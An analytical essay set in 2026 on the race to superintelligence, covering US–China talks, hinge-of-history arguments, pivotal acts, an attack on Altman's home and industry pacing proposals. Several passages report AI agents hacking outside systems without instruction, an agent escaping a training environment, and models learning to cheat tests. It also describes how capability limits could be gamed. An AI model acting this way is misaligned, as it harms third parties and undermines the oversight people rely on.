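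On the public evidence of late 2026, an American Manhattan Project to beat a Chinese one would probably be a mistaken race. This could change within months if the Chinese government took over Chinese companies' chips, stopped laboratories from releasing models or kept leading researchers from travelling. Belfield suggested watching for such signs, and American officials can see them more easily than the Allies could see what German laboratories were doing in 1942.

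China may have more reason to be afraid than the United States does. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, several of them say they are building superintelligence, and Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese officials might not care that the money is private. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer that a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai had complained that the Action Plan's talk of a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

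### The hotline of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Trump prefers this name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence.

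Economic officials had met in New York before the summit to discuss sharing information about risks and early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

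The announcements do not define an incident or say that either country must report one. They also give no date for the channel to open, and reports from that weekend describe it only as a plan. If officials have used it since, they may have good reason not to disclose it.

A hotline could still prevent a disaster. In the summer of 2026, models from American companies broke into real computer systems without permission. If one got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could explain what had happened. But a call can't prove that a country has no secret project, just as a denial from Heisenberg couldn't have reassured the Allies in 1941. If Beijing denied having a secret superintelligence project, an American president would still need some way to check.

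## Urgency among advocates of AI safety

Many people who want to stop the race to superintelligence believe in a decisive moment as firmly as the people racing. They think humanity may have only a few years to avoid extinction, and that hardly anyone in power understands this. Most respond by writing, lobbying and marching. A few have argued for much more drastic steps. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a young man of trying to kill Sam Altman. The man had previously written about the dangers of AI.

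### The hinge of history

"We live during the hinge of history," the British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011. He thought people would soon have far greater power to change themselves and their surroundings. If they used it wisely for a few centuries, they would survive their most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk, he added that humans might be the only intelligent beings in the universe, which would make their extinction an even greater loss. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that Parfit gave hardly any arguments for the claim.

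Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued for the idea of a decisive moment in a 2021 series of blog posts called "The Most Important Century". He expected AI to automate scientific research, which could bring centuries of change in a few years and let whoever was in charge set the shape of society for a very long time. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. But he ended with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because he didn't know which actions would help and thought hasty ones might do harm.

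Belief in a decisive moment is common among longtermists, who think our actions matter most for their effects on the very distant future. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill wrote that many longtermists he knew seemed to see a better than 30% chance that this is the most influential century ever.

### How strong the evidence must be

William MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks his friends' estimates are much too high. He tests the claim that we are among the million or so most influential people who will ever live. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person can expect to do by spending money or effort then, rather than investing it for later.

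He starts by treating us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a random person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the chance is more like one in a million trillion. To raise the probability that we are among them from one in 100 million to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour that claim by about ten million to one. By comparison, a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance favours its hypothesis by about three to one.

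MacAskill also finds the claim fishy. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important time in history should suspect their own reasoning first. He quotes Li Si, a minister who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China more than 2,200 years ago because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did conquer its rivals. The dynasty fell about fifteen years later, though the idea of a united China outlasted it.

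Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the subject. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and fill the galaxy, while Parfit thought the present mattered because humanity might not survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. In that case, one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people from now on. The starting probability is therefore at least

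10% × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000,

which is some thirteen trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

The reply is even stronger if the question is when to act. If this generation is the last, no later one can do better, so a 10% chance of extinction means at least a 10% chance that now is the best time left to act. But both results assume that 10% figure, which is what people disagree about, and no one can work it out by counting people.

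MacAskill thinks the best argument that our time is special is the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Today's fast growth therefore can't last long, and people are more likely to invent something decisive while technology is changing quickly. This is a reason to think the next few thousand years are unusual, but it doesn't single out this decade.

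MacAskill also objected in 2020 that the case for a decisive moment in AI consisted of informal arguments without data. This objection is weaker now because several more years of rapid progress in AI have supplied some data. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Rapid progress is good evidence that the window is short, weaker evidence that the outcome will be permanent, and no evidence about who should act.

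### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. For much of that time he thought that a single group might have to save everyone with a "pivotal act", one drastic step that prevents later disaster. In June 2022 he set out his reasons in a long list of ways AI could kill everyone.

He argued that the makers of a superintelligence must align it correctly at the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Even if one careful group managed this, others would soon be able to build a superintelligence too, since computing power gets cheaper and ideas spread. He saw little hope that governments would stop them all, so the careful group would have to use its AI to do it. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to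 train AI. He did not recommend this particular act, but used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

The idea of a pivotal act combines all three parts of the decisive-moment belief: that time is short, that the result is permanent, and that only one group can be trusted to act.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley, had heard versions of this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that a careless project would probably build a deadly one if the world let it. But he denies that the first careful group must therefore attack the others. He argues that long before this group had AGI, it would probably have other startling capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help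 to regulate the technology.

Critch thought that even planning a pivotal act would do harm. A laboratory with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Its staff would find it hard to cooperate with other organisations, and would begin to suspect each other as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Because staff change jobs, rival companies would hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to win.

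The Armstrong model supports this last point. Teams in the model generally take fewer precautions the more they mind losing, and a company has more to lose if it expects the winner to wreck its computers.

Critch wanted humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want an AI company to control that ability. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course together through a series of smaller acts. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

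Critics replied that Critch was too hopeful about institutions. One commenter wrote that it is no use calling something the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." This seems to be the real disagreement, and events since 2022 have not settled it. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Critch had hoped outsiders would respond to evidence this way, although a call for action is far from an enforceable limit.

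### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises whenever several groups can each take a step that affects everyone.

Suppose that ten groups could each carry out some harmful act, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. Because one mistaken group is enough for the act to happen, there is a 65% chance that it will.

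Szilárd ran into this problem early in 1939, when he asked other physicists to keep their fission results secret. Frédéric Joliot, in Paris, refused and published his results in April. German physicists who read his paper wrote to their government within the month.

Bostrom and his colleagues advised that if only one group wants to act, it should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it may be wrong. It could do this by following the majority. If six of the ten groups had to agree before any of them acted, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 65% to about one in 6,800.

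This assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. But AI safety advocates often read the same books and take money from the same donors, much as the analysts at RAND relied on the same secret estimates. If all ten groups were always wrong together, the chance that someone acts would be only 10%, but a vote could not reduce it further.

The curse can also block good acts. If any of the ten groups can veto such an act, the same error rate leads to a wrongful veto 65% of the time, so the curse is not always a reason to do nothing. It also applies to AI companies. If ten companies could each build a deadly AI, only one has to misjudge its own model. Advocates who worry about such a mistake also have good reason to worry about their own judgement.

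### Warnings that attracted builders

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing a critic, but some evidence supports his claim. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference Yudkowsky had helped set up. In 2015, Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog.

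Yudkowsky and Bostrom warned that AI would be the most powerful technology ever and that the first superintelligence might determine the whole future. A reader who believed this and trusted himself had a strong reason to build it, so it isn't surprising that the warnings encouraged people to start AI companies. Yudkowsky regards the founding of one of them, OpenAI, as a disaster. Still, DeepMind's founders already wanted to create AGI, and nobody can say how much later the companies would have started without the warnings.

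Money also links the two sides. Ough reports that two donors to AI safety work, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, are investors in Anthropic. They say they invested to help steer a more careful company. The researcher Parker Thayer suspects that Coxon's warning was part of a well-funded campaign for regulation. Other critics think such regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. Moskovitz and Tallinn have a conflict of interest, but it is hard to tell whether it leads them to favor or oppose regulation, because strict limits on AI could also make their shares worth much less.

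The science writer Philip Ball argues more broadly in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and that tech leaders have cultivated a myth of their own genius which makes their products seem dangerously powerful. The history of OpenAI partly supports him, since fear of AI and ambition to build it have often gone together. But that history also suggests that much of the story came from outside the industry, years before there were any products to sell.

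### Strikes on data centres

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky refused to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for TIME he proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would track every advanced chip. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that this might risk nuclear war.

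Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, as they enforce other laws, and that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing. The difference matters because governments would debate a treaty in public and announce the penalty beforehand, whereas a pivotal act would rest on one group's judgement. But the country under attack would not have agreed to the treaty, and billions of people in neutral countries would share the risk of war.

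Whether a strike is worth that risk depends almost entirely on how dangerous the AI is. Suppose that a strike has a 10% chance of stopping a project for good and a 5% chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss from war is 2.5% of humanity. If the project would otherwise have a 95% chance of killing everyone, the strike saves an expected 9.5% and is clearly justified. If that chance is only 10%, the strike saves 1% and does more harm than good. With these invented figures, the strike breaks even when the project has a 25% chance of killing everyone.

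Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and his support for airstrikes on data centers follows from that estimate. People who find this position monstrous usually disagree with the estimate. But even if the estimate is right, strikes may not work. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's richest donors. He planned to give away billions, much of it to prevent disasters from AI and pandemics, and his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers could not withdraw about $8 billion, because his trading firm, Alameda, had taken their money. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

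Indifference to risk explains Bankman-Fried's conduct better than urgency does. In a podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and defended playing round after round. Each round raises the average number of Earths by 2%, so after ten rounds the average is 22% higher. But the chance that anything is left is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 840. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at his trial that he had made a similar remark about a coin toss, and the judge referred to this when sentencing him.

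Someone who reasons in this way will stake other people's money on any bet with a favourable average outcome, whether or not there is a deadline. Prosecutors showed that FTX had given Alameda secret privileges since 2019, long before Bankman-Fried did most of his giving. The most pressing deadline came in the summer of 2022, when lenders demanded their money back and Alameda repaid them with customers' deposits in an attempt to save the business. A belief that AI would soon decide everything may have made him value fast money more, but the trial produced little evidence of this.

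The customers eventually recovered what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed, partly because its administrators sold the Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. As with Häggström's taxi, the lucky outcome doesn't excuse the decision to gamble with customers' money without asking them.

### The attack on Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos swore that the attacker was a 20-year-old man from Texas. She alleges that about an hour and a half later he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene and more incendiary devices. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI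 CEO's home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the man travelled to California to kill Altman. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which in law includes firebombs. California has charged him with two counts of attempted murder and with attempted arson, among other crimes.

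The evidence about motive comes mainly from a document that police say he was carrying. According to Villalobos, he appears to have written it. It discusses "our impending extinction", calls for other attacks, and lists the names and addresses of people who run or fund AI companies.

He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers dispute that he was a political attacker. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender calling the case "a property crime at best". In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He may not have acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported in June that police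 were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf.

If the allegations are true, mental illness and fear of extinction could both have played a part. Psychosis can distort whatever a person is already worried about, so the document alone can't show whether he would have been violent if he had never heard of AI risk.

### Rules against violence

The suspect had visited the online forums of two protest groups, and both have rules against violence. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, also forbids its members to break the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI until Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, threw them out for wanting to use civil disobedience.

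PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described the group's contact with the suspect, who had posted 34 messages on its public chat server in about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when someone answered with a firm yes. The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

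In November 2025, a co-founder of Stop AI reportedly suggested giving up the group's rule of nonviolence and allegedly assaulted another leader during the argument. Callers then told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI removed him, and he was still missing when Goldman wrote about the incident in April 2026.

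Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. San Francisco's district attorney also blamed "incendiary rhetoric", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In milder comments quoted by Local News Matters, Altman said that much criticism of AI comes from sincere concern, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

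Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could make violence more likely. AI's promoters may also make violence more likely. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that presenting AI as inevitable can create a sense of desperation.

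PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something useful to do and others who will urge restraint. That is plausible, but the alleged attacker had found two such movements and neither held him back. Banning someone protects a group's reputation and its other members, but it can also leave a troubled person without anyone to urge restraint.

The unilateralist's curse shows why these rules have to be absolute. If 100,000 people are convinced that AI will soon kill everyone, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding that violence is justified, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will decide it is. If a movement allowed violence whenever a member thought the stakes were high enough, it would leave the decision to the member with the worst judgement.

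*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. Rejecting violence is consistent with believing in the danger, though critics sometimes say that advocates who truly expected extinction would do more than hold up signs. Killing an executive would not stop the other companies or erase what their researchers know, and it would turn the public against the people asking for limits. Most advocates believe that time is short and extinction is permanent, but they do not believe that only they can act, and they want governments to do it.

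Some advocates go beyond lawful protest. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 after a two-hour sit-in. On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike is dangerous, but the striker takes the risk himself, so it is not reckless in the sense that Trinity and the R-16 were.

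One person's crime also does not count against a belief that many others hold peacefully, because the crime does not change how dangerous AI is. To judge the danger, people would have to look at how the models behave in tests, including those that the companies have not released.

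## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though no one had told them to. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had long argued that they had to build powerful AI because others would, were both asking for limits on their whole industry.

### A request for brakes

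On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then develop their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the signers feared that AI would advance faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

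The signers included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers wanted the industry to be able to slow down if it needed to. They carried on with their work, unlike the biologists of 1974, who gave up the experiments that worried them. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the usual reason in a comment beside his signature: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

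Amodei went further in September, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a group of badly aligned agents would do. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He was forecasting from a single incident, though he noted that milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

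He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act on their own to any serious extent, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and he thought an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

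This reverses Anthropic's founding argument. In 2023 the company said it had to build large models because some dangers would appear only in them. Once those dangers have appeared, the same reasoning favours stopping to study them. That is a respectable reason to change one's mind, but it also means that Anthropic accepted the case for slowing down only after it had reached the front of the field.

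### Outsiders inside the company

The first step in Amodei's plan was for each frontier company to give a team from an independent organisation, such as the AI testing group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with evaluators by late November.

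Amodei compared Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. The evaluators can look and report, but they can't delay a training run, and they have access only because Anthropic promised it. They are a partial outside check that has a much closer view than NASA's safety panel had, but no more power than the panel did.

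Even so, they could help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where rivals struggle to slow down together if each can hide its newest systems. An evaluator who sees those systems every day could tell the other companies, or the government, whether a promised delay was real. This would require evaluators at every leading company. OpenAI's two essays on limits, which followed in November, name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

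The other two steps depend on governments. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of these agreements would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, as it would be for the two railway companies in the prisoner's dilemma. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

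### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and they agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and in use
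- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Only the fourth layer has any power over a company, and directors answer to shareholders, who have a stake in how fast the company moves. The accord also lets a company train models as fast as it likes, provided its controls keep up.

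Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had people who saw the danger, as did the maker of the Challenger's boosters. More internal controls would produce more warnings, but executives could still ignore them.

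Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The article cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. A poll is no substitute for consent, but the people who bear the risk have rarely been asked for their views.

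Amodei's international step soon met resistance. In early October, a week after announcing the hotline with China, Trump rejected calls to work with the country on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he explained that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

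He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Unlike withholding a model from the public, the wait limits its use inside the company.

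Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce either measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the company can presumably use what it learns to train a better model in January.

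The waiting period does more because it applies to each new frontier model in turn. The AI Futures Project compared Anthropic's 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first. These are its median estimates of the delay:

| Waiting period | Until AI can do all AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
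| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. They also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the comparison between the training delay and the waiting period is probably more reliable than the individual numbers, because a model that overestimates or underestimates the speed of progress should be wrong about both in much the same way.

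The training delay still has value even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to improve alignment, and it gets six weeks for that work either way. But the delay does not give the world six extra weeks before those capabilities arrive.

Some readers doubted that it was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably bring out a whistleblower. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking whether Anthropic had planned to start in November. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading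 that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a delay that threatened the company's position would more likely have lowered the price.

### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles. The first is that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit.

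Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. They argued that shared rules would keep companies from falling behind because they were careful.

A limit needs a measure, and eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, p, to the fragment of text that actually comes next. Then

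loss = the average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always split its probability evenly between two fragments, one of them right, would have a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 over the same range. Since the difference in loss is less than a quarter of a point, any useful limit based on this loss would have to be exact to the second decimal place.

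Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures, called loss an excellent research tool, and explained why he doubted that it could serve as a limit by itself.

One problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. The differences are so small that a company whose test code was slightly harder to predict would appear well short of a limit it had already passed. A company could also choose harder code on purpose.

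Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies reward a model for good answers. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures put OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but a general index of capability scores them at 127 and 142.5. The difference comes from training after pretraining. If companies could not lower the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, and Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". Rewards also teach models to cheat on tests.

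Kaplan works for a competitor, but independent evidence supports him. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The cap might slow progress less than that, because a capped company would spend more on the uncapped methods.

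The proposal still has some use. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of OpenAI, called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Pachocki also disclosed information that helps rivals judge OpenAI's progress. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is harsh about their intention but accurate as of December 2026, when no company had to obey a numerical limit.

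### What the states can enforce

In the United States, the only measures with legal force came from state governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state has required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

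OpenAI's current revenue is about $1 million every ten minutes, so the fine won't deter a company that thinks breaking the law will help it win, though the publicity might. The companies' duties are to publish, report and submit to audits, none of which limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one.

A company can't withdraw a state law on its own, as it can a voluntary promise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause by publishing a new policy. New York's law also exempts companies below a revenue threshold, which partly answers the complaint that AI companies want regulation to keep out small competitors.

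Congress could still override the states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a federal law that would mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei also says, in a passage Lifland quotes, that the government should be able to block a model's release as well as its training or use inside a company. An independent regulator with that power would be a full outside check. Lifland expects bitter arguments over individual decisions, since nobody can yet measure these risks well, but prefers them to letting companies judge themselves.

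### Halting or pacing

Lifland and his colleagues think all this falls far short. They believe that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that if the United States slows down alone, it will use up its much shorter lead over China before the safety work is finished. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

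Amodei answers that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits will be great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

His first reason is the strongest, but it is hard to reconcile with his own figures. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A country with a six-month lead can't slow down by a year and still be first unless its rival slows down too. Amodei hopes to widen the gap with stricter controls on chip exports, and Chinese companies that learn from American models would slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Without these effects, even the slowdown he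 wants seems to need an agreement with China.

The AI Futures Project's plan has the opposite weakness, because it would pause development before anyone has agreed to anything. The harm depends on how long the pause lasts. If the lead over Chinese companies is nine months, three months of negotiation would reduce it to about six, assuming those companies did not speed up. A government might accept that loss for a real chance of a treaty. An open-ended pause could use up the whole lead, and the project itself would end the pause if talks failed.

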